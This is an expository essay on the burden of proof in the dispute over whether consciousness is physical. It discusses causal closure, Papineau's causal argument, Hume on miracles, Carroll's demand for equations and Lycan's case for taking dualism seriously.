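# The burden of proof over whether consciousness is physical, and the record of apparent violations of physical law

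## What is in dispute, and what a burden of proof is

In a letter to the philosopher René Descartes dated 6 May 1643, Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia gave an early and clear statement of the dispute over whether consciousness is physical. Descartes held that the soul, or mind, only thinks and takes up no space, while the body takes up space and does not think. Elisabeth asked how such a soul could make the body move voluntarily. In Jonathan Bennett's modern English version of the letters, *Correspondence between Descartes and Princess Elisabeth* (2017), she argues that how a thing moves seems to depend on how hard it is pushed, how the push is made, or the surface and shape of whatever pushes it. A push needs contact, and Elisabeth could not see how something immaterial could touch anything. Only a thing that takes up space has a surface and a shape, and Descartes had said that the soul takes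 up none.

Descartes answered on 21 May that this was the wrong kind of account to ask for. He said we have one basic notion for bodies, another for thought and another for the union of the two, and we go wrong if we try to understand how the soul moves an arm on the model of one body moving another. He compared the soul's action to that of weight, which people had long thought of as a quality that carries a rock downward without pressing a surface against it. Elisabeth replied in June that she did not see why this idea of weight, which Descartes himself thought mistaken, should lead her to accept that an immaterial thing can push a body. She said she would find it easier to grant the soul matter and extension.

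Elisabeth and Descartes were already disagreeing about the burden of proof, though neither put it that way. Elisabeth assumed that anyone who says the soul moves the body must explain how. Descartes thought that ordinary life leaves nobody in doubt that it does, and that the demand for a mechanism came from a confusion.

### The positions

Suppose someone has a headache and reaches for a painkiller. All sides can agree that this involves physical activity in the nerves, brain and muscles. They disagree about whether the ache itself, the way it feels, is also physical.

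Gertler, in *Dualism*, defines physicalism as the thesis that everything, consciousness included, is physical or necessitated by the physical. Many philosophers say "materialism" instead, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* treats the two names as interchangeable. *Physicalism* explains "necessitated" with an example from the philosopher David Lewis. A dot-matrix picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, but all there is to the picture is dots and gaps, and two pictures can't differ in symmetry unless their dots differ somewhere. A physicalist thinks the physical facts determine whether someone has a headache in the same way that the dots determine whether the picture is symmetrical.

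Dualism is the view that the ache is something over and above the physical. Most dualists today do not believe in a soul like Descartes's. On the view Gertler describes, the felt quality of the ache is a non-physical property that arises from brain activity according to laws of nature. Those laws might have been different, so the same brain activity could have occurred without the ache.

Dualists disagree about what the ache does. Interactionists hold that it changes what happens in the brain and so helps to move the hand. Epiphenomenalists hold that brain activity causes both the ache and the reaching, and that the ache has no physical effects. Mørch (2023), in *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness*, also describes overdetermination dualism, the view that the brain state and the ache each cause the movement, though the brain state alone would have been enough.

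Causal closure, or the completeness of physics, is the thesis that earlier physical causes fully fix the chances of every physical effect. The thesis is stated in terms of chances because of quantum physics, where the earlier state of a radioactive atom seems to settle only how likely the atom is to decay. Closure causes trouble for interactionists because, if it is true, the physical state of the person and the room a moment earlier settles how likely the hand is to move, and working out that chance doesn't require mentioning how the headache feels.

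### Two claims that people run together

"Consciousness is not physical" can mean that experience is something over and above the physical, or that experience moves matter in ways physics would not predict. An epiphenomenalist accepts the first claim and rejects the second, and different evidence bears on each.

Gertler points out that even a perfect correlation between a type of neural activity and a type of experience would not decide whether the ache is something extra, because a dualist who believes in laws linking the two expects the same correlation. The case that it is something extra rests largely on thought experiments. Frank Jackson describes a scientist called Mary who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived in a black-and-white room, and who seems to learn something when she first sees red. David Chalmers asks us to conceive of a zombie, a physical duplicate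 of a person that has no experience. Philosophers disagree about whether such cases reveal anything about what exists or only about how we think, and recording more neurons would not settle that disagreement.

Interactionism implies that somewhere between the sore head and the moving hand, a physical event, such as the firing of a neuron, must have a different chance of occurring from the one the earlier physical state gave it. This is what physicalists mean when they object that a non-physical mind would violate physical law. An instrument could in principle detect such an event, and a thorough search that found none would count against interactionism but not against epiphenomenalism.

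The word "physical" complicates the dispute. Montero observes in *Varieties of Causal Closure* that physicists study whatever turns out to be fundamental, so if good evidence appeared for fundamental mental properties, they would, or should, try to work out how those properties behave. She mentions the physicist Eugene Wigner's hypothesis that acts of consciousness collapse the quantum wave function. A complete future physics could contain such a law, and then a mind that moved matter would violate nothing in it. Yet consciousness would still be a basic feature of the world, which physicalists deny. Montero therefore takes "physical" in this debate to mean "not fundamentally mental". A violation here means a departure from laws that involve nothing fundamentally mental.

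*Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism* (Lowe, 2000) describes the other complication, which is that an interactionist can accept one form of closure. Suppose a brain event is sufficient for a hand movement, but only because it first produces a mental event that helps to cause the movement. The movement then has a sufficient physical cause, the brain event, but it also has a mental cause, without which the hand would not have moved. So interactionism is compatible with the principle that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause.

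This is a good point against loose statements of closure, but the interactionist is still making an empirical claim. Someone who knew the entire physical state of the brain at 90 milliseconds, and only the laws of physics, would make the wrong prediction about the hand. The philosopher David Papineau, whom Lowe quotes, asks for physical causes that "suffice by physical law to fix the chances" of their effects, but in Lowe's case the chances depend partly on a law about mental events. Lowe replies that stricter principles go beyond the evidence. He thinks it extravagant to require a sufficient physical cause at every instant before the movement when nothing has yet been found out about those instants.

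### The causal argument

Papineau's argument for physicalism, in the form that Gertler takes from his 2002 book *Thinking About Consciousness*, has three premises:

1. Some conscious experiences have physical effects.
2. All physical effects are fully caused by purely physical prior histories.
3. The physical effects of conscious experiences do not always have two distinct causes, each sufficient alone.

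It follows that the experiences in the first premise are identical with some of the physical causes in the second. The ache helped to move the hand, physical causes fully accounted for the movement, and the movement had no second, redundant set of causes, so the ache was among the physical causes. Elisabeth leaned in much the same direction, since she would sooner attribute matter to the soul than accept that an immaterial thing could push a body.

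Each kind of dualist has to reject a premise. The epiphenomenalist rejects the first, and must accept that how much a headache hurts has no influence on whether anyone takes a pill for it. The interactionist rejects the second, and the overdetermination dualist rejects the third. Gertler compares overdetermination to two alarm clocks going off together, either of which would have woken the sleeper on its own. One such case is easy to accept, but it is harder to believe that the same redundancy occurs every time anyone acts on a feeling. Lowe, who defends interactionism, says this reply looks suspiciously ad hoc.

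The argument matters to the burden of proof because it connects the two claims that the previous section separated. Findings about brains bear directly only on whether experience moves matter in ways physics would not predict. But for anyone who accepts the first and third premises, including a dualist, evidence that it has no such effects is also evidence that experience is nothing over and above the physical.

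However, Montero notes that the argument applies only to mental phenomena that have physical effects. Its conclusion is also stronger than most physicalists want. If the ache is identical with one type of human brain event, a creature with a different sort of brain could not have that ache. Most physicalists therefore say that the physical necessitates experience without being identical to it. Gertler points out that they then face a version of the same problem, since a brain event that is sufficient for the physical effect seems to leave nothing for a distinct ache to cause.

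Some philosophers state the second premise, closure, as the principle that no physical effect has a non-physical cause. Lowe objects that this wording begs the question, because it makes the third premise unnecessary and merely asserts what the interactionist denies. The premise must be one that evidence can support without assuming the answer. Papineau relies on physiologists' failure to find special forces in living bodies, whereas earlier critics of interactionism often appealed to the conservation of energy.

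### Burden, presumption and standard

A burden of proof is a duty to give evidence for a claim. Until that duty is met, the opposing view stands as a presumption. Both ideas are most familiar from the courts. In a criminal trial the prosecution carries the burden, and if it fails, the presumption of innocence stands and the defendant goes free. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. In most civil cases the claimant only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. American courts also have a standard in between, "clear and convincing evidence", which they apply, for example, before committing someone to a psychiatric hospital against their will.

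The burden of proof attaches to a claim more than to a person, so a party can bear it on one issue but not on another. In England, for example, the prosecution must prove that the defendant killed the victim, but a defendant who pleads insanity must prove the insanity, though only to the lower civil standard.

Failure to meet a burden of proof also does not show that a claim is false. In 1995 a jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of two murders, and in 1997 a civil jury found him liable for the same deaths. The verdicts need not conflict, because the first jury could acquit him if the prosecution had not proved its case beyond a reasonable doubt, without finding that he was innocent.

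Courts have such rules because they must reach a decision, and because they consider it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. Neither reason carries over neatly to philosophy, where anyone may suspend judgement indefinitely. Scientists do have something comparable. By convention, particle physicists announce a discovery only when background noise alone would produce a signal that strong no more than about once in 3.5 million tries. Until someone meets that standard, physicists keep using the existing theory, but they do not treat one unsuccessful search as proof that it holds everywhere.

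Someone who says that the dualist has the burden of proof may mean that if the dualist fails to meet it, physicalism is true, or that researchers should carry on as if it were, or only that the dualist has given us no reason to change our minds. People switch between these meanings, though the first needs much more support than the last. The burden also depends on which claim the dualist is making. Interactionists say that matter in brains departs from laws that contain no mental terms, so it seems fair to ask them for measurements. Asking epiphenomenalists for the same measurements would be a mistake, because their view predicts no departure, but we can ask them for a good argument for adding something to the list of what exists.

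Mørch writes that physicalism has become the default view in philosophy and science. This correctly describes what philosophers believe, but it is easy to exaggerate. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020 records the answers of 1,785 philosophers, about 23 percent of those invited. Of the 1,733 who answered the question about the mind, 51.9 percent accepted or leaned towards physicalism, 32.1 percent accepted or leaned towards non-physicalism, and 16.6 percent gave some other answer. Of the smaller group who answered a more detailed question about consciousness, 33.0 percent favoured functionalism, which defines mental states by their causes and effects, and 13.3 percent favoured the identity theory, which equates them with brain states. Another 22.0 percent favoured dualism, and under 8 percent favoured panpsychism, on which even fundamental particles may have simple experiences.

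Other answers suggest that many physicalists see some force in the opposing arguments. Of the respondents, 62.4 percent said that there is a "hard problem" of consciousness, that of explaining why brain processes come with experience at all, and this group is too large to consist only of non-physicalists. On zombies, 36.5 percent thought them conceivable but not possible, and 24.4 percent thought them possible.

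The default is less clear outside philosophy departments. *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025) describes a survey that asked laypeople the same questions about consciousness and digestion. They generally judged digestion to be physical, but their judgements about consciousness were mixed.

Counting philosophers is a poor way to assign the burden of proof. Mørch dates the turn to physicalism to around the 1950s and 1960s, before which most philosophers seem to have been idealists (who take reality to be fundamentally mental) or dualists. If the burden always fell on the minority view, it would have changed sides then simply because the majority did. Gertler suspects that dualism seems to start with the greater burden because physicalism is simpler, in that it would need fewer basic kinds of thing and fewer basic laws. But simplicity is usually a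 reason to prefer one theory over another only when both fit the data equally well, and dualists argue that physicalism leaves out some of the data, namely what experience is like.

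## The case that non-physical causes must be proved

### Sensations as the one exception

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart gave the argument from simplicity its best-known form in *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959). He wanted to avoid concluding that people who report an after-image, such as the yellowish-orange patch someone may see after looking at a bright light, are reporting something irreducibly mental. His main reason was Occam's razor, the rule that we should not suppose more kinds of thing than we need. Scientists increasingly treat living things as physical and chemical mechanisms, and Smart expected that they would one day explain even human behaviour this way. Sensations would then be the only things without a physical explanation, which he found "frankly unbelievable".

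Smart proposed that sensations are brain processes, in the way that lightning is an electrical discharge. Saying that they are merely correlated with brain processes would still treat the two as separate things, he argued, as footprints are separate from the burglar who left them.

Smart also objected to the laws that dualists need. He expected physicists to discover new basic laws, but thought they would relate simple things, such as particles. A basic law about sensations would have to mention arrangements of perhaps billions of neurons, and nothing known in science resembles that. He called sensations tied to the physical world by such laws "nomological danglers", a term he borrowed from the philosopher Herbert Feigl ("nomological" means relating to laws).

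Smart thought that no experiment could decide between materialism and epiphenomenalism. He compared the choice to one between ordinary geology and the theory of Philip Gosse, a nineteenth-century naturalist who held that the earth came into existence about 4000 BC with the fossils already in the rocks. No fossil can refute Gosse's theory, but scientists reject it because it leaves millions of facts, such as the shape of each pterodactyl bone, unexplained. Smart thought that epiphenomenalists similarly have to take a large number of odd laws on trust.

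Many of Smart's opponents agree with him about the experiments. The panpsychist philosopher Philip Goff makes the same point in *Science vs Scientism in Consciousness Research* (2023). A dualist explains a correlation between brain activity and experience by a law of nature, while Goff can say that conscious particles combine in the brain.

Smart called much of his own case "a confession of faith", and he held that simplicity favours materialism provided that both theories fit the facts equally well and no good philosophical argument forces us to accept dualism. Gertler objects that simplicity only breaks ties, but Smart had already granted this. They disagree about whether there is a tie. Smart also wrote, however, that if an argument did seem to compel belief in danglers, he would suspect a catch in it. This is a much stronger use of simplicity, as a reason to distrust the arguments meant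 to show that materialism leaves something out.

Gertler doubts that simplicity is evidence for materialism. She draws on the philosopher Michael Huemer to show that it is circular to argue that simplicity is probably a sign of truth because scientists prefer simple theories and their theories succeed. We infer that a successful theory is true because its truth is the simplest explanation of its success, which already assumes that simplicity is a sign of truth. She also cites Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science, who thinks that a preference for simple theories can be justified as a way of getting accurate predictions but knows of no argument that connects the simplicity of the identity theory with its truth. This is a serious problem for Smart in particular, because if materialism and epiphenomenalism predict the same observations, neither can be the better predictor.

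In *From Materialism to Physicalism*, Melnyk replies that everyone relies on simplicity in this way. Biologists can't refute a creationist story designed to fit all the fossils, yet they rightly count the fossils as evidence for evolution. Melnyk thinks doubting simplicity altogether is no more reasonable than doubting that the future will resemble the past.

This seems right about Gosse, but the comparison with dualism is weaker than Smart made it sound. Gosse has to accept each bone as a separate brute fact, whereas a dualist might need only a few general laws. Gertler also notes that some non-physicalist views may be about as simple as physicalism, such as the view that experience is the inner nature of the things physics describes. So simplicity gives us little reason to dismiss dualists' arguments, such as those about Mary and zombies.

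### Evidence against well-tested laws

Interactionists face a further demand for evidence because their view conflicts with laws that physicists have tested. David Hume's essay "Of Miracles" (1748) is the classic discussion of how much evidence such a claim needs. Hume defined a miracle as a violation of a law of nature. He argued that all the experience supporting a law is also evidence against any report of a violation. He concluded that we should believe a report of a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous if the report were false.

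Suppose a kind of event really happens on one occasion in a million, and a witness falsely reports it on one occasion in a thousand. Over a million occasions, the witness will make about a thousand false reports and one true one. Any particular report is therefore almost certainly false, even though the witness is right 99.9 percent of the time.

Hume thought that testimony could sometimes be good enough to establish something so strange. He imagined that writers in every language agreed that the whole earth had gone dark for eight days from 1 January 1600, and that travellers everywhere brought back reports of the same tradition. In that case, he said, philosophers should accept the event and look for its cause.

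Hume also discussed an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. He thought the prince reasoned well, although the reports were true. But he added that frost was outside the prince's experience, not contrary to it, since the prince had never seen water in a cold climate. The prince therefore needed strong testimony, though not as much as for a miracle. Physicists have tested their laws mostly on simple systems outside living brains, so an interactionist can argue that the brain may be outside their experience, as frost was outside the prince's.

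Hume was also writing about testimony to single events in the past. Interactionists usually claim that a non-physical cause affects the body every time a person acts on a feeling. If they are right, laboratories could look for the effect repeatedly instead of relying on witnesses. Because this makes the burden easier to meet, the fact that nobody has met it is more of a problem for interactionists.

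The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised a shorter version of Hume's rule in his 1980 television series *Cosmos*: "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence." The sociologist Marcello Truzzi had already published nearly the same maxim in the 1970s. The word "extraordinary" is a problem because people disagree about what is extraordinary. A physicalist may find it extraordinary that a feeling should move matter, while a dualist finds it extraordinary that matter should feel anything. Hume's version is better in this respect because it compares the claim with a record of observations, not with what surprises us.

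Truzzi came to think that many people who used the maxim forgot that critics can also have a burden of proof. In his 1987 essay "On Pseudo-Skepticism", he agreed that the person who makes an extraordinary claim has the burden of proof, and that the burden grows with the strangeness of the claim. A sceptic who says only that the claim is unproved has nothing to prove, but one who says that it is false, or that some ordinary error explains the evidence for it, has also made a claim and must support it.

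A physicalist can say "nobody has shown me a mental force" without having to prove anything, but takes on a burden of proof by claiming that there are no such forces and using this as a premise in the causal argument. The second premise of that argument is causal closure, a claim about every physical effect there has ever been.

### Papineau's argument for closure

Papineau accepts that closure needs a defence. In *Philosophical Naturalism* (1993), he sets out to show that physicalism is "not a prejudice" but follows from some evident truths. He also thinks his opponents have a burden. When he discusses how philosophers should study the mind, he says the onus is on anyone who wants to exclude relevant and well-confirmed scientific findings.

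Papineau's fullest defence of closure is in *The Rise of Physicalism* (2001). Gibb reconstructs the argument in *Physical Determinability*. Papineau at first thought that closure followed from the laws of conservation of energy and momentum. He then saw that it doesn't, because those laws do not settle what kinds of energy exist. They allow a distinctively mental energy, not made up of any physical kind, as long as every physical gain matches a mental loss. To get from conservation to closure, Papineau therefore needed to show that there is probably no such mental energy or force, and he gives two arguments for this.

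The first, the argument from fundamental forces, is an induction. Forces that appear different, such as friction and the pull of a muscle or a spring, have regularly turned out to be made up of a few basic forces, all of which conserve energy. Friction, for example, comes from electrical forces between the atoms of the two surfaces. So we should expect any force of will to be made up of the same basic forces.

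Papineau does not rely on this argument alone. An induction from friction and springs makes a special mental force less likely, but someone can accept those results and still think there is one more basic force, which acts only in living bodies or in brains. Many nineteenth-century scientists held a similar view, accepting the conservation of energy but treating vital or nervous energy as another form of energy. If the first argument had been enough, they should have given up such forces as soon as they accepted conservation. According to *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism*, a post on a philosophy of mind blog, Papineau thinks the evidence became overwhelming only in the middle of the twentieth century.

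Papineau thinks physiology made the difference. If special forces moved matter in living bodies, detailed research on nerves, muscles and cells should have found some sign of them, and it has found none. This second argument draws its evidence from living bodies, where the first is weakest. The two also support each other, since an unsuccessful search is more convincing when there was already reason to doubt that the thing existed. Papineau concludes that closure has been "fully established by over a century of empirical research", at least by normal inductive standards. The strength of the physiological argument depends on how closely researchers have looked and whether they would have detected a small effect in a living brain.

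Gibb points out that Papineau's reasoning has gaps even if he is right that there is no mental energy. He has to assume that nothing can redistribute energy and momentum without supplying some. The philosopher C. D. Broad suggested in the 1920s that mental events might do this by prompting one physical event to pass energy to another. Papineau also has to assume that a non-physical thing could affect a physical system only by changing the amount or distribution of its energy or momentum. Gibb, who defends a form of dualism, rejects this second assumption. However, her objection is to the step from conservation to closure. If a mind redirected energy in the brain without adding any, neurons would still behave differently from what we would expect given their physical surroundings, and physiologists could in principle notice.

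*Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* raises a different worry, based on the view, which goes back to Bertrand Russell, that there is no causation in fundamental physics. The basic equations mostly work equally well forwards and backwards in time, and they relate the entire state of a large region to a later state, without picking out one event as the cause of another. If that is right, fundamental physics supplies no examples of physical causes producing physical effects, and an inductive argument for closure loses much of its evidence. Physicalists also need to show that causation itself is physical. They cannot use the causal argument for that, and if they appeal to simplicity instead, it is unclear why they should not have relied on it from the start.

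This is a problem for anyone who uses causes to derive physicalism from physics. It matters less to the burden of proof, because the claim that interactionists must deny can be stated without the word "cause". That claim is that the earlier physical state and the physical laws fix the chances of what matter will do next.

Melnyk requires less of such evidence than Papineau does. He regards physicalism as a very broad scientific hypothesis, and he thinks we may accept a scientific hypothesis if it is more probable than each of its rivals, even if its probability is below one half. He also rejects the complaint that the evidence does not count because it is logically consistent with dualism. A defendant's fingerprints on a murder weapon are consistent with a frame-up, but they are still evidence of guilt. If Melnyk is right, physicalists can meet their burden without proving closure. But his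 opponents can use the same lower standard, and a view that meets it may still be more likely false than true. He also admits that the evidence for physicalism about the mind is not yet of the same sort as the evidence for physicalism about everything else.

### The demand for equations

Interactionists must hold that present physics makes wrong predictions somewhere. In a passage from "What Experience Teaches" that *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* quotes, David Lewis argued that if anything non-physical influenced the movement of particles, present physics would be mistaken, not just incomplete. Either particles would change their motion with no force acting on them, or there would be a further force quite unlike the four that physicists know. Lewis concluded that people who believe in such effects are betting against physics, which he considered rash. He thought epiphenomenalism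 would be a safer position for a dualist.

The physicist Sean Carroll goes further in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics* (2021), asking interactionists to say exactly which equation they would change. He argues that physicists already have the complete laws for the matter in everyday life. These laws, which he calls the Core Theory, combine the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's theory of gravity. The theory does not cover black holes, dark matter or the Big Bang, but it applies wherever gravity is weak and interacting particles do not exchange too much energy. Experiments have confirmed it for exchanges of up to about 100 billion electron volts, while the chemical reactions in living things involve less than 100 electron volts. Physicists would have to be wrong about the theory's range by a factor of over a billion for the brain to fall outside it.

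An interactionist also cannot easily add a new particle or force to the theory. Carroll argues that any new field strong enough to affect the brain would already have shown up in experiments. He makes a similar argument against the idea that each electron has a mental state. Physicists know how many states an electron can be in, because the number affects how electrons scatter off one another. If an electron could also be "happy" or "sad", the scattering rates would differ from those physicists observe.

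Carroll does describe ways in which a mind could make a difference. One is to alter the chances in quantum mechanics. For each possible outcome *a* of a measurement, the theory gives a number ψ(a), called the amplitude, and the Born rule turns it into a probability:

p(a) = |ψ(a)|²

An interactionist could replace this with a rule in which the probability also depends on some mental fact M(a):

p(a) = f(ψ(a), M(a))

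Such a rule might speed up or slow down certain chemical reactions in the brain, and experiments on equipment without a mind would never reveal it. The other possibility is that particles change slightly in mass or charge when they are part of a conscious brain. Carroll notes that this would seem to violate the conservation of energy and momentum, unless matter exchanges energy with a "mental sector".

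Carroll objects that nobody has worked these ideas out, though he does not claim to have ruled them out. A serious proposal would have to specify the mental quantity M, explain how it changes over time, and give the function f. It would also have to be compatible with existing experiments and explain what happens to the conservation laws. He puts the demand more briefly, as "Show me the equations", in *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)*, a blog post from the same year.

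This is a fair request for a finished theory but a lot to ask of a new idea. People can have good evidence that a law fails before anyone knows what should replace it. A reliable measurement of neurons firing at a rate the law doesn't predict would show that something was missing, even without a formula for f. The demand is more reasonable when there is no such measurement, because an interactionist with neither data nor equations has given physicists very little to test.

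The most promising way to resist Carroll's argument is to suppose that the laws of physics change only in very complex systems. Philosophers call this strong emergence, where the whole has powers that do not follow from the laws governing its parts. Carroll concedes that particle physics experiments do not necessarily rule this out, since they usually involve only a few particles at a time. But he points out that it would overturn the Core Theory's principle that what a field does at a point depends only on the fields at that point. Under that principle, an electron cannot respond to being in a brain rather than a rock. The brain is not an extreme environment for an electron either, because by the standards of particle physics it is almost empty space, even though it contains about 10²⁷ particles.

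All this shows that physics gives us no reason to expect its laws to fail in brains. An emergentist can accept that, because the reason is supposed to come from consciousness. The dispute then depends, as it did with the Indian prince, on how much experience with one kind of system tells us about another. Carroll has the stronger case as long as nobody has found a discrepancy, since the locality of the laws has held up wherever physicists have tested it.

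According to Carroll, Goff suggested in their 2021 podcast debate that strong emergence could produce new behaviour without really violating the Core Theory. Carroll was right to reject this, because if the theory gives one probability for an event and the true probability is different, the theory is wrong about that event.

Goff has another reply, which requires no change to the equations. He holds that physics describes what matter does but not what it is in itself, and that matter in itself is consciousness. Carroll objects that consciousness would then explain nothing. He compares a coffee cup on a wooden table with one on an iron table. The iron does hold up the second cup, but to explain why the cup doesn't fall, we need to know only that it is on a table. Similarly, the same software can run on different hardware, so the hardware doesn't explain the result.

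Goff answered this in *A Surprise Point of Agreement With Sean Carroll* (2021). He wrote that hardware still does something even if different hardware could do the same job. If his consciousness underlies his behaviour as a laptop's hardware underlies Microsoft Word, he argued, it has as much of a causal role as anyone could reasonably want.

Carroll and Goff are asking different questions. Carroll asks what would make a difference to behaviour, and a world of conscious matter would behave just like a world of unconscious matter. Goff asks what causes behaviour in the actual world. His reply is a good answer to the charge that consciousness would have no effects, but it also means that no observation of behaviour could favour his view over physicalism.

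Carroll argues that when people say they have experiences, their saying so is a physical event, which the Core Theory explains in the same way whether or not the underlying matter is conscious. He concludes that such statements are no evidence for anything non-physical. Dualists and panpsychists will answer that their evidence is the experience itself, which each person has before saying anything about it. The disagreement over whether experience counts as data is much the same as the one Smart and Gertler have about simplicity.

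Other philosophers have also tried to add the mind without changing the equations. Simpson (2024), in *Cosmopsychism and the Laws of Physics*, argues against Carroll that the cosmos as a whole could have mental properties that explain why it is orderly, without changing the known laws or breaching closure. Carroll's demand for equations does not apply to views like this. Goff begins *Putting Consciousness First*, his 2021 reply to Carroll and other critics, by writing that it is time for those who think consciousness is fundamental to stop justifying their existence and get on with building a research programme.

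## The case that materialism is itself unproven

In *Giving Dualism its Due*, Lycan (2009) reports that he has been an unwavering materialist for forty years but no longer thinks the arguments favour materialism over dualism. He thinks the arguments for dualism fail too. He admits, "I do not proportion my belief to the evidence." The paper grew out of a seminar in which he played a committed dualist as energetically as he could and found that a person could live with the position.

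Lycan defends the version of dualism that most philosophers find hardest to believe, Descartes's belief in a soul. In *Is property dualism better off than substance dualism?*, Lycan (2012) argues that believing only in non-physical properties, as most dualists now do, is hardly easier to defend, even though it commits a person to less. It is no clearer how a non-physical property could move matter than how a soul could. People who believe only in the properties must also explain how a wholly physical brain comes to have them, a problem that believers in a soul don't face.

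### Lycan on the arguments for materialism

Lycan finds surprisingly few arguments for materialism. He can't recall any from Gilbert Ryle, who mocked Descartes's soul as the "Ghost in the Machine". U. T. Place, who founded the identity theory, did not argue that we need to be materialists. Lycan thinks Smart was perhaps the first to give reasons. Like Smart, he can't believe that sensations are the one exception to physics, but he says that refusing to believe something is not an argument against it.

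Lycan, like Gertler, replies to Smart's argument from simplicity that simplicity only helps us choose between theories that are otherwise equally good. He adds that the correlations between mental states and brain states that Smart wanted to explain were never found. His example, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is everyone who believes that a Frenchman has been assassinated in Trafalgar Square. There are no "Frenchman" neurons, and we have no reason to expect all these people to share a pattern of brain activity that a neuroscientist could identify. This is convincing about beliefs, but as Lycan says in a footnote, Smart never claimed such correlations for beliefs. Smart's argument was about sensations, where the evidence is better. For example, electrically stimulating a particular spot in the visual cortex tends to make a person see a flash in a particular part of the visual field.

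David Lewis and David Armstrong independently found a better argument:

1. Pain is whatever state plays a certain causal role: injury typically causes it, and it typically causes wincing, crying out and so on.
2. The state that plays this role is the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre.
3. So pain is the firing of C-fibres.

The conclusion follows, but Lycan thinks a dualist can reject both premises. Lewis and Armstrong took the first to be true simply because of what we mean by "pain", so an imaginary case is enough to refute it. For example, a contraption of beer cans might have a state that played the role without feeling like anything. For a dualist, pain is first of all what feels like pain, and we had to discover that injuries cause it. The second premise assumes that only one state plays the role, but an overdetermination dualist thinks both the nerve firing and a non-physical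 pain do.

Armstrong also argued that we have no good reason to believe in anything that has no effects. Lycan answers that we know some things about the future, even though future events can't have caused our beliefs. Armstrong added that neurophysiologists would be astonished to hear of non-physical causes in the brain, and Lycan replies that such causes might accompany the physical ones.

He makes the same reply to Papineau's causal argument, and adds that quantum physics lets a dualist deny that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. This last point does not count against the more careful version of causal closure, on which physical causes fix only the chances of physical effects.

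Lycan relies on overdetermination three times, though he himself calls it "silly and stupid". He asks what evidence there is against it, and apart from simplicity there is little. Lycan shows that a dualist can escape these arguments this way, but overdetermination gives most dualists less than they want. Koksvik points out in a master's thesis, *In Defence of Interactionism* (2006), that if overdetermination is true, experience doesn't make the difference we think it makes. If the brain state was enough to move the hand towards the painkillers, the hand would have moved without the ache.

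### Lycan on the objections to dualism

Lycan counts nine standard objections to Descartes's dualism, and thinks a dualist can answer all of them fairly respectably. The most serious is Elisabeth's, that nobody can say how a soul could move a body. Lycan admits there is still no good model of this, but points out that philosophers have no agreed theory of causation either. On one popular theory, a cause is roughly something without which the effect would not have happened, and he sees no reason why a physical event could not depend on a non-physical one in that way.

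Lycan also suggests that dualists drop the idea that minds have no location, and suppose that the mind is where it seems to be, in the head behind the eyes. Two physical things can't be in the same place at once, but a mind without mass, charge or particles could share the space with a brain. This in effect gives the soul the extension that Elisabeth wanted, though not the matter. It also solves the "pairing problem", which asks why a soul moves one body when an exactly similar soul moves another, because each soul moves the body it is in.

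Lycan says he is not qualified to judge the objection that dualism conflicts with the laws of physics, and cites philosophers who think the conservation laws leave room for souls. Another objection is that natural selection could not have produced souls, because nothing immaterial could help an animal survive. Lycan replies that many traits are by-products of useful ones, and that a soul that moves a body could be useful in its own right.

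The philosopher Paul Churchland complained that neuroscientists can explain a great deal and dualists hardly anything. Lycan agrees, but thinks this compares a science with a philosophical theory. Dualism's rival is materialism, which does not explain much by itself either. Lycan also responds to the complaint that nobody needs souls to explain behaviour. He says dualists did not invent minds as a hypothesis about other people's behaviour, since everyone knows their own mind from the inside.

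Churchland also argued that if the brain only supplied the mind with sensations and carried out its decisions, brain damage should leave reasoning and emotion mostly intact, which it does not. Lycan answers that no dualist ever claimed the brain does so little. The senses deliver rather little information compared with the richness of what we see, so the brain may have to do an enormous amount of processing before the mind can use it. A soul might also need a brain for complicated reasoning, as most people need a calculator for complicated arithmetic.

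This is the least satisfying of Lycan's replies. A dualist can adjust the theory to fit any finding about brain damage, whereas materialists expected such damage to affect every part of mental life. Lycan concedes that materialists better explain why the brain matters so much to the mind. That is surely some evidence for materialism, even if a dualist can accommodate it.

The two remaining objections are that we could never know another person's soul, and that nothing makes a set of thoughts belong to one soul rather than another. Lycan thinks both depend on the problem of interaction. If souls cause behaviour, we can infer other people's mental states from what they do, and thoughts belong together because they are connected with one body.

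Lycan concludes that "on points" materialism is not significantly better supported than dualism. He remains a materialist because he finds dualism too implausible to take seriously, and he attributes his faith in materialism to his worship of science. He accepts that calling a view implausible is not an argument against it, though he is inclined to think that doing so is not irrational. He also says he would not want the paper to turn anyone into a dualist.

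Lycan's way of weighing the arguments is a little generous to dualism, however. He asks whether each argument would force a committed dualist to concede, and if it wouldn't, he gives it almost no weight. But evidence can support a view without forcing anyone to accept it, as Melnyk's fingerprint example showed, and several weak pieces of evidence can add up. Lycan makes a good case that nobody has proved materialism, but he has not shown that dualism is about as likely.

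### Necessity and identity

Gertler thinks that no observation could prove physicalism, however good the neuroscience becomes. Physicalists say that the physical facts necessitate experience, but we can observe only what is the case, and infer from that what is possible. If you see a cat on a mat, you know that cats can be on mats, but you can't see that something had to be the way it is.

She imagines a law of nature by which lighting candles and reciting certain words always summons a ghost. That perfect correlation would not make the ghost physical. Likewise, a perfect correlation between neural activity and pain would not make pain physical, so physicalists also have to rely on armchair reasoning, though they often criticise dualists for doing so.

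Physicalists can reply that this would rule out far too much. Everyone accepts that water is H₂O, and most philosophers think it could not have been anything else. Chemists concluded from evidence that water and H₂O are the same substance, not two things that always appear together and need a law to connect them. A thing can't exist without itself, so, as Saul Kripke argued in the 1970s, evidence for an identity is also evidence that it is necessary.

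An identity also seems to need no further explanation. In 1999 the philosophers Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker illustrated this with Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens. A historian who thought they were two men might wonder why they were always in the same place. After learning that they were one man, the historian would only have to explain how that man came to have two names. If pain is a brain process, asking why the two always occur together makes no more sense than asking why Twain was always where Clemens was.

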